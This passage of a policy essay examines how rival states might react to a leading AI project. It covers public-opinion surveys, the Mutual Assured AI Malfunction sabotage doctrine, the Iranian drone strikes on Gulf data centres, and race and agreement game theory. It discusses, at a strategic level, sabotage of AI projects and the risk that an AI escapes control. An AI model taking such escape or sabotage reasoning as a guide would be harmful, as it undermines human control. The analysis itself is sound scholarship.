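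In Britain, about 34% supported striking the non-democracy and 21% the democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53% and 42%. Respondents thought non-democracies more dangerous and felt that striking them was less immoral, according to *Separate but Unequal* (Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, 2024). The difference of 11 to 13 percentage points is substantial, but about a fifth of Britons and two-fifths of Americans still supported striking a democracy.

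Rathbun and colleagues doubt that democracy itself caused the difference. In an earlier replication by other researchers, people who read the word "democracy" were more likely to assume that the country was rich, Christian, mostly white and an American ally. Rathbun and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they also told some respondents the population's racial make-up. In the first, only the more ethnocentric respondents, those with a strong sense of their own group's cultural superiority, favoured democracies, and their preference disappeared when the country was non-white. In the second, describing the country as non-white reduced the effect of democracy by 45%.

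Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed these data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* and reached the opposite conclusion. They report that respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one, and that respondents remained reluctant to attack democracies when they knew the country's racial make-up. They also had two people read hundreds of respondents' own descriptions of the imaginary country, none of which mentioned skin colour. This is fairly strong evidence against race as the main explanation for the public as a whole, but weaker evidence against its influence on the most ethnocentric people.

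The dispute matters for AI because it affects whether a leader could make itself look less threatening. If foreigners respond to democratic institutions, a government can reassure them by keeping its AI project accountable to courts, voters and a legislature, but no reform would help much if they respond to race or culture.

The rival today is China, where public opinion may follow a similar pattern. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large survey experiment in which the Chinese public was also more reluctant to use force against democracies. But in another experiment, in China and Brazil, Chinese respondents no longer appeared to distinguish between democracies and other states once they knew whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. In both countries, UN approval affected opinion more than democracy did. International approval may therefore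 matter to people who care little about how a foreign country is governed, though in that experiment it gave people a reason to support force rather than protecting a target from attack.

### What carries over to AI

Public opinion is a poor guide to what a government would do about an AI leader. A public that dislikes the idea of an open strike can somewhat restrain an elected government, but it can't object to sabotage it never hears about. Chinese leaders also answer to their public less directly than British or American ones do. The surveys show that people from different political systems use identity to judge danger, but a small group of officials with secret intelligence may not weigh it the same way.

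The nuclear cases involve real governments, but mostly strong ones judging weaker ones. The United States could have attacked China in 1963 at far less risk to itself than China would run by attacking the United States over AI today. A strong state can also treat friends differently from rivals, ignoring a weaker friend's new weapon because it would still be the stronger of the two if the friendship ended. A state that is behind in AI lacks that protection, so misjudging the leader's intentions could do it much more harm.

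The best-documented American and Israeli cases also involved democracies judging autocracies. But if the main AI rivalry remains between the United States and China, an autocracy will be judging a democracy, and it may not see elections as a sign of good intentions. Haas's theory implies that it could see them as a sign of bad ones, because a democratic leader might want to spread its system. Egypt's and Pakistan's plans against democratic neighbours suggest that being a democracy may not reassure an autocratic rival.

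The evidence fits companies and international bodies even less well. Neither has fought a war with China or Russia, so past war, the best predictor of attacks on nuclear programmes, can't be applied to them directly. Rivals would probably judge them by the states they thought were in control. Beijing would judge a company based in California largely by the American record, and an international laboratory might be judged by the record of its largest funder.

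### When the shift in power is very large

The most serious challenge to this evidence is that a big enough shift in power could make identity irrelevant. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would put everyone else at the leader's mercy, whereas a bomb makes a state harder to attack without giving it that much power. Sobek, Foster and Robison's comparison of nuclear programmes across many countries provides some support for putting power first. It found that the risk of armed conflict depended on how close a state was to acquiring the bomb. The builder's identity usually changes little as a programme nears completion, so the approaching shift in power must explain much of the added danger.

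The objection is stronger the longer the advantage lasts, because an advantage that lasts for generations will pass to governments that nobody can yet foresee. Suppose that each successive government of a friendly leader has a 5% chance of turning hostile, and that the chance is four times as high, 20%, for an unfriendly leader. Over ten governments, the chance of at least one hostile government is 40% for the friendly leader and 89% for the unfriendly one. Over thirty, the chances are 79% and almost 100%. If the advantage were permanent, even a close ally would have reason to worry about who might eventually control it.

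The calculation assumes that each government's attitude is independent of the previous government's. Wendt would reject this, since he thinks friendly dealings build trust that later governments inherit. Institutional binding, in which a powerful state accepts rules and joint decisions that limit its use of power, could also make a hostile turn less likely. But a leader with a decisive advantage could break those rules, so the objection still largely holds when the lead is both overwhelming and permanent.

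However, governments don't know whether they face such a lead, and this uncertainty makes perceived intentions matter more. Suppose a rival will act against a leading state once it sees more than a 5% chance that the leader will dominate it. The rival believes that a friendly leader with a decisive advantage would dominate it 10% of the time, and an unfriendly leader 60% of the time. If the rival sees a 5% chance that AI will produce such an advantage, the risk of domination is 0.5% from the friendly leader and 3% from the unfriendly one, so it acts against neither. If it sees a 30% chance, the risks are 3% and 18%, so it acts only against the unfriendly leader. If it sees a 90% chance, the risks are 9% and 54%, so it acts against both.

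Nobody knows whether the present American lead can compound, so rivals in late 2026 are probably unsure how threatening it is, which is when the leader's identity matters most. Identity would matter less if they became convinced that one actor's AI was improving itself too fast for them to catch up. A friendly reputation might then stop protecting the leader when its lead is most valuable.

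## Sabotage and strikes against a leading AI project

Even a friendly leader could become a target if its AI began to improve too fast for others to catch up. The best-known account of how rivals would respond is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, and that any state that seeks dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

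### How MAIM is meant to work

MAIM draws on states' fears that a rival will misuse superintelligence or lose control of it. A state that expects either has a reason to disable the rival's project while it still can, and a rival that foresees this has less reason to start the project.

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's AI project before any attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison shows that such campaigns happen, but it is less useful as a guide to China's behaviour, because the United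 States was far stronger than Iran and China has no such advantage over the United States.

The possible responses form a ladder, with espionage at the bottom, then covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and open attacks on data centres and their power supply near the top. A state would start with the milder steps, so that the first incidents served as warnings and left time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a description of how states will behave, and they do not call for attacks. But they also want governments to maintain the arrangement, so their paper is partly advice.

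They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that it could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one.

Without rules, a frightened government might strike too early or hit a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to make the arrangement more stable. Rivals would tell each other which projects would provoke them and how their response would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them heavily. Inspections, perhaps partly carried out by AI, would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The simplest form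 of MAIM needs no treaty, because states can already spy on and sabotage one another, but the more stable forms need verification and enforcement.

These measures require a leader to leave its most valuable asset exposed. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, notes that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. He also mentions that a government can place likely targets near civilians so that an attacker has to expect a stronger response, a tactic that conflicts with the advice to build far from cities.

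### Delaney's three premises

In his IAPS article, Oscar Delaney reduces MAIM to three premises and estimates the chance that each is true if the earlier ones are. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that acts against it.

| Premise | Estimate | A strong reason to believe it | A strong reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce an AI that nobody controls | Nuclear deterrence might survive even superintelligence |
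| China will then act, delaying American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China will not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating others | AI work might survive in hardened sites, or Washington might think China is bluffing |

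Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. These probabilities are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten would give 39%.

Delaney's figures also imply about a 17% chance of a more dangerous outcome, in which China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. A wider war would be most likely in that case. The estimate combines a 42% chance that the first two premises are both true, which would mean China does serious damage to American AI, with a 40% chance that the United States then refuses to back down.

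The first premise depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improves too suddenly, China may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never get a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would give China time to react. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even good spies would find it easier to learn what an American laboratory had built than to predict how it would affect the balance of power.

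The main reason for the second premise is specific to the United States. Delaney points out that Washington has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as challenging its core interests, and he finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. But he also notes that victory, though guaranteed by such an advantage, could still bring heavy losses. An American government might leave China alone if a few Chinese warheads survived, or if fighting China meant giving up trade and growth.

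As for the third premise, Washington would find it easier to back down if China offered to limit its own AI too. If China attacked while still racing to advance its own AI, Washington would probably escalate instead. American hawks might also portray any settlement as surrender.

Delaney treats whether MAIM would be desirable as a separate question. The answer depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe in a hurry, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one under American domination. People who agree about the facts could therefore want opposite policies. Those who favour MAIM would leave data centres open to sabotage, while those who favour an American victory would fortify them and threaten severe retaliation.

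### Whether the threat of sabotage would make a race safer

A state can't stop a dangerous project in time unless it can tell that the project is dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who count chips and data centres may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts and from many laboratories at once. Spying to check a project's progress also looks much like spying to steal its results.

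Such monitoring could often go wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 suspected projects are close to a runaway lead, and that intelligence officers recognise 4 of them but also raise the alarm over a tenth of the 95 harmless ones. They would miss one dangerous project and raise 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so fewer than a third of their alarms would be right. With evidence this weak, states would probably act more readily against an enemy than a friend, even under a rule that applied to every monopolist.

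Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, since a state would not accept limits on its own AI without a way to detect and stop cheating. MAIM did not create the visibility problem, but the threat of sabotage also gives a leader a reason to hide its work, and nobody yet knows whether it would lead to more openness or more secrecy.

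A related objection concerns the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI leader could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify a response. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that rivals can monitor the red line and that nobody can do what is forbidden without crossing it.

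Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a full recursion is a usable red line and that vague ones can also deter. American generals have indicated, without giving an exact threshold, that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years. Even with that much time, a recursion is a poor match for the power grid example, because a nationwide blackout is sudden and shocking, while a laboratory could automate its research gradually and its rivals might not agree on when people had stopped directing the work.

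Soon after the MAIM paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) challenged it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack came could block it. Mazarr restates this case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more exposed than this implies. They argue that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

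The two sides have partly different goals in mind. Mazarr doubts that an attack could cripple a whole national industry, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would count sabotage as a success if it delayed the riskiest project or made that project much more expensive. Their goal is easier to reach, but it helps only if governments use the extra time to reach an agreement or make AI safer.

The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. But retaliation limited to China's AI industry might not deter them, since a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own programme to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess.

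Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, which was that neither superpower could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, striking first would be the expected response to a rival's progress. He and his colleagues warned that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His own proposal relies on mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Such resilience would undermine MAIM, since sabotage can't deter a project that would survive it.

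Hendrycks and Khoja consider escalation unavoidable if rational states race to superintelligence without cooperating. They think early, limited sabotage would at least reveal whether the leader was willing to negotiate. They also say MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the leader still loses its project. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a leader that has lost a training run to an unknown attacker, or to what may have been an accident, has received no message and does not know whose demands to meet. Secrecy protects the attacker from retaliation, but it makes limited sabotage much less useful as a warning.

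### Whether an international project would be exempt

Under MAIM, a leader's good reputation matters little. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They think even American allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. This is close to Mearsheimer's view that states fear power regardless of who holds it. Mueller gives more weight to how a rival sees the leader. He observes that the danger of a Chinese preventive attack would disappear if Beijing welcomed an American lead, although he calls that an ambitious hope for now.

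Delaney's estimates show how much the leader's identity could matter even within MAIM. His second premise, which he puts at 60%, rests largely on China's distrust of the United States. If a leader with a more reassuring history lowered that estimate to 20%, the overall chance of MAIM taking hold would fall from 25% to about 8%. Rivals would still fear a loss of control and worry that a later government might behave differently.

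Rivals might also sabotage or strike an international project. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund, and compare them with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They class such a project as a variant of the monopoly strategy. If the United States and its friends pooled their work, China would still face a superintelligence it did not control.

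But the paper's conclusion allows for a recursion that proceeds slowly under multilateral supervision, with negotiated sharing of the benefits. An international project could therefore escape sabotage under MAIM if it met some fairly demanding conditions. The states able to sabotage it would need to help supervise it. It would have to move slowly enough for them to notice a problem and object, which a project racing to stay ahead of national laboratories might not do. Those states would also need a share of what it produced, because otherwise some members could use the results to pull far ahead of the rest.

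The last condition follows from what counts as a threat under MAIM. A reader who defended the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article explained that the danger lies in the gap between states' capabilities, not in how capable any one state's AI is. The reader counted stealing a model as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. By that reasoning, a powerful international system that all members could use equally would threaten them less than a weaker one that only one member could use.

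Mueller suggests much less might be enough. He thinks even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed able to moderate American behaviour. In the earlier illustrative formula, the allies' influence would lower q, the chance that the leader uses a decisive advantage against the rival. But it would not give China a way to stop the project if the allies failed, so it might prevent an attack only while the lead was modest.

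A joint American and Chinese project would satisfy both countries but still exclude others. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leader, because Russia has little chance of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, so a project that excluded it could remain a target even after the United States and China agreed to cooperate.

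### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a rival's AI lead. The closest recent case is Iran's attack on Amazon's Gulf facilities in March 2026, but it had a different purpose. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reported that Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states.

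On 1 March several of those drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to companies and governments. Amazon's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, mentioned only "objects" that had hit a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire at about 4.30 pm local time. About 36 hours later the company confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that another strike had damaged a third site nearby in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

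The strikes damaged buildings and cut their power. Amazon divides each of its regions into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three zones in the UAE had gone offline together. It cited the Uptime Institute, which described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Banking apps stopped working across the region. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline.

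Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. They also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), an analysis from a think tank critical of American military policy, attributes the choice of targets to how the Gulf's AI industry had grown. The Emirati company G42 had agreed to phase out Chinese equipment to get American chips, and it became one of only two non-American firms on the Iranian list. The analysis also cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets. That would make AWS useful to the war effort, but the reports do not establish that the three damaged sites did any of this work.

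The attack differed from the preventive action that MAIM describes. Iran was already at war and was striking countries that hosted American troops, one day after losing its leader. Its stated reasons concerned that war, not a future American monopoly on superintelligence. Hitting the three sites was also unlikely to slow American AI much, since they provided ordinary cloud services to the region and the leading American laboratories did not depend on them. In September 2025, Mueller had anticipated that a war over something else, such as Taiwan, could lead either side to attack the other's AI industry.

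A country at peace that bombs a data centre risks starting a war, but Iran was already under bombardment and had much less to lose. Delaney similarly argues that Chinese attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. The leader's AI may therefore be in most danger during a conflict that has little to do with AI.

The strikes showed that a few drones can put large data centres out of action for months. They are much weaker evidence of what an attack on the whole American AI industry would achieve. The Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran and served a single region, whereas the American industry is large and varied, and Mueller expects that crippling it would take far more than a few small strikes.

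Rivals can also identify a project with a country even when its owners did not intend this. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Iran's armed forces released a video in April threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati firm, leads the project, but American companies are its partners and supply its chips, and the site is near an air base that houses American troops. Iran treated the project as part of the American side. Rivals could view an international laboratory the same way if it depended on American chips and was near an American base, even if many governments owned it.

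The UAE has since begun to redesign the campus. The original plan was a single 10-square-mile site using 5 gigawatts of power. According to Reuters' sources, the first phase will go ahead with extra protection, while the rest will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

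Emirati officials had just seen how drones could damage exposed data centres, so they chose to disperse and protect theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want large data centres to remain visible and vulnerable so that rivals can stop a dangerous project without a war. If the leading AI powers did the same as the Emiratis, rivals would find it harder both to see what a leader was building and to sabotage it.

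## Racing to catch up and refusing to join agreements

States that can't sabotage or bomb a leading AI project, or think trying is too dangerous, can still speed up their own work or refuse to sign the leader's agreements. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United States and China to slow AI development together. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that both governments rejected the idea within days.

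### When racing is the rational choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose either an ordinary pace or an accelerated one, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or an AI that nobody controls.

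A country that accelerates while the other keeps to the ordinary pace gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers the ordinary pace as long as the other keeps to it.

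The leader's identity affects B, the value of coming second. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If the loser expects nothing (B = 0), a country gains 20 by accelerating alone, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner would be harmless and the loser expects 80 (B = 80), a country gains only 4 by accelerating alone, and an agreement to go slowly could last.

However, if A is larger than B, a country in this model will always accelerate when it believes its rival is accelerating. It faces the shared danger either way, so holding back would not make it safer. This holds even if the leader is harmless. The result changes in an extension suggested by Abraham and colleagues, in which the danger is greater if both countries accelerate.

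In the table below, the leader races whatever the rival does. If the rival races too, its chance of finishing first rises from 30% to 50%, but it adds an expected loss of 10 from accidents. The table leaves out the risk from the leader's own project because that risk is the same either way.

| What the rival expects of the leader | Value of coming second | Payoff from slowing down | Payoff from racing |
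|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Equally likely to be harmless or hostile | 40 | 58 | 60 |
| Hostile | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The rival races if it puts the chance that the leader is hostile above 37.5%, and slows down if it puts the chance below that. If racing added an expected loss of 25 instead of 10, the rival would slow down even if it were sure the leader was hostile. If racing added no expected loss, the rival would race even a leader it knew to be harmless. The leader's identity therefore matters most to governments that take the risk of accidents seriously without thinking it overwhelming.

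An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the US and Chinese governments are in a "suicide region", where each knows that the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. Public statements only partly support this. Trump has called fears that AI will take over a "hoax", and if he believes that, he has little reason to slow down. By contrast, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI in an essay, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

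Countries also make this choice many times before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, both will keep to the ordinary pace if

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

Here C is what a country gets each round while both keep to the ordinary pace, and F is what it gets by accelerating alone. In the earlier example with a hostile winner, the bracket equals 10. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the ordinary pace needs to yield only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating, but if the chance is one in two, it needs to yield 10 more. Restraint is therefore easier to agree on while AGI seems distant.

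Countries can support restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

### Why both sides may choose sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) applies similar reasoning to sabotage. In the single-round version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country's payoff is 10 if neither interferes, and sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 5 and raises the saboteur's by 2. Each country then does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, getting 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back and 7 instead of 5 if the rival sabotages. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each by cooperating.

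Root finds that the incentives worsen when a breakthrough could produce destabilising "wonder weapons", when either side could strike first, and when the game is repeated. The effect of repetition is surprising, because it usually lets players punish cheating. But punishment may come too late if an early advantage carries over into later rounds.

The incentives can improve once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong aims, and the spread of the technology. Those dangers could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. Every other country would then have to decide whether to accept a rule that barred it from having AGI.

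### The argument that racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race also make it dangerous. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, rivals have a motive for preventive attack. Without good security, rivals can keep up by stealing the work, and the leader gains little by racing. Better security does not remove the motive to attack, because a rival that can't steal the work may turn to force.

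If the same assumptions hold, loss of control is also more likely. Gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very sudden progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop methods of control. An AI able to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, it would give a few people enormous power at home, so a democracy that raced to protect itself could lose its checks and balances.

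Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, the kind of game Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The payoffs for when only one country races appear to be swapped, because as printed they would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country did. Switching them to match the text gives 2 to the country that races alone and 0 to the one that holds back. Each country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still provide enough assurance.

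This result depends on winning being worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In their example, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if they abstain there is a 20% chance that China will build it. They will build it if they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, but would do better to abstain if they consider it less than half as bad. The argument for restraint is therefore more persuasive between countries that would find each other's victory tolerable.

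Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that this holds only if each is confident that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

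Researchers disagree about whether governments could check that rivals were complying with an AI agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect enormous data centres to reveal a superintelligence project, although training spread over many sites could change this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House volume, are more pessimistic about checking compliance for AI in general. Military and civilian systems often work in the same way and run throughout the economy, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. States outside the cartel might see its rules as a way to keep them behind.

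### Why a state that is behind refuses

Many people in China saw the September proposals this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a "speed limit" for American and Chinese AI while repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called the letter an attempt to preserve a disappearing market lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

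The suspicion is partly justified, because a rule that applies equally to both countries can still preserve the American lead. Suppose China is six months behind. If both countries have to advance at the same speed, China will still be six months behind when the agreement ends. If both have to stop where they are, the United States keeps the better system. Under a ceiling on capability, however, China could keep working until it caught up.

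A country that is behind loses by accepting a speed limit if it expects to close the gap without one, but it may gain if it expects the leader's AI to start improving itself very quickly, because the limit would stop the gap from growing. China's refusal is some evidence that its leaders expected to catch up, though they may also have been holding out for better terms. Forecasts of a wider gap had not visibly changed the argument by 2 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that day that "development is paramount".

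Some American proposals take this objection into account. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will not agree to be permanently second, and want Washington to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. The history of arms control may make Beijing even more cautious. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

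The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar inequality part of international law. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

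India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. It wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations that balanced those of other states, but the treaty set them no deadline for disarmament. The cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear power also favoured China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. Indian officials called the treaty discriminatory. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and further weapons in 1998.

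Nearly every country other than India eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so unequal terms don't always lead to refusal. Many members didn't want a bomb, couldn't build one or had a nuclear-armed ally. India, by contrast, had capable scientists and a hostile nuclear neighbour. An unequal AI treaty would probably face the most resistance from countries in a similar position, which could hope to catch up and would fear the consequences of staying behind.

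Weaker states sometimes join arrangements that they wish had never existed. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber attributes this to "go-it-alone power", which a group of states has when it can go ahead without the others. The others can then no longer keep things as they were and must either join or be left out. In Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred a North America without a free trade bloc. Once the United States and Canada had made their own agreement, Mexico risked losing trade and investment by staying outside, so it sought a deal too.

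If Gruber's argument applies to AI, even a feared leader could attract members by controlling access to chips and models. G42's agreement to phase out Chinese equipment looks like an example. But members that join only for access may leave when they find another supplier. A state that can manage without that access can refuse to join at all. Foreign suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India after its 1974 test, but India kept its nuclear programme, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted it from the main restrictions without requiring it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's investment in its own chips and open-weight models could likewise make exclusion from an American arrangement easier to bear.

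### When the leader refuses

A leader may also refuse to join agreements, since limits on the most advanced AI would bind it first. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest American reasons in a speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states.

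The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Vance, by contrast, was worried about too much regulation. Britain and the United States had both signed a similar declaration with China at Bletchley Park in 2023, under previous governments.

The Paris statement was not binding, so neither signing nor refusing it would have much reduced the United States' freedom of action. A binding slowdown would restrict it far more. In September 2026 Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give up the American edge over China, according to Qi. Rivals that hear these statements may become more afraid of how the United States would use its lead, and more willing to race.

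### Objections to the organiser and to the terms

Changing who runs an arrangement will win over a state that accepts the terms but distrusts the organiser, but it will do little for a state that objects to the terms. India objected mainly to the treaty's unequal terms. A committee of eighteen nations, including India, had negotiated the treaty, and an international agency carries out the inspections, so a more neutral organiser would not have removed the inequality. Britain likewise did not object to France hosting the Paris summit. The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is harder to classify, because Moscow distrusted the body that would run atomic energy and also objected to the order in which each side would make concessions.

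China's objections in 2026 also include both kinds. One analyst said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. A DeepSeek engineer wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. These complaints are about who would be in charge, and putting a neutral body in charge might address them. Washington could object in the same way to the world AI organisation China has proposed.

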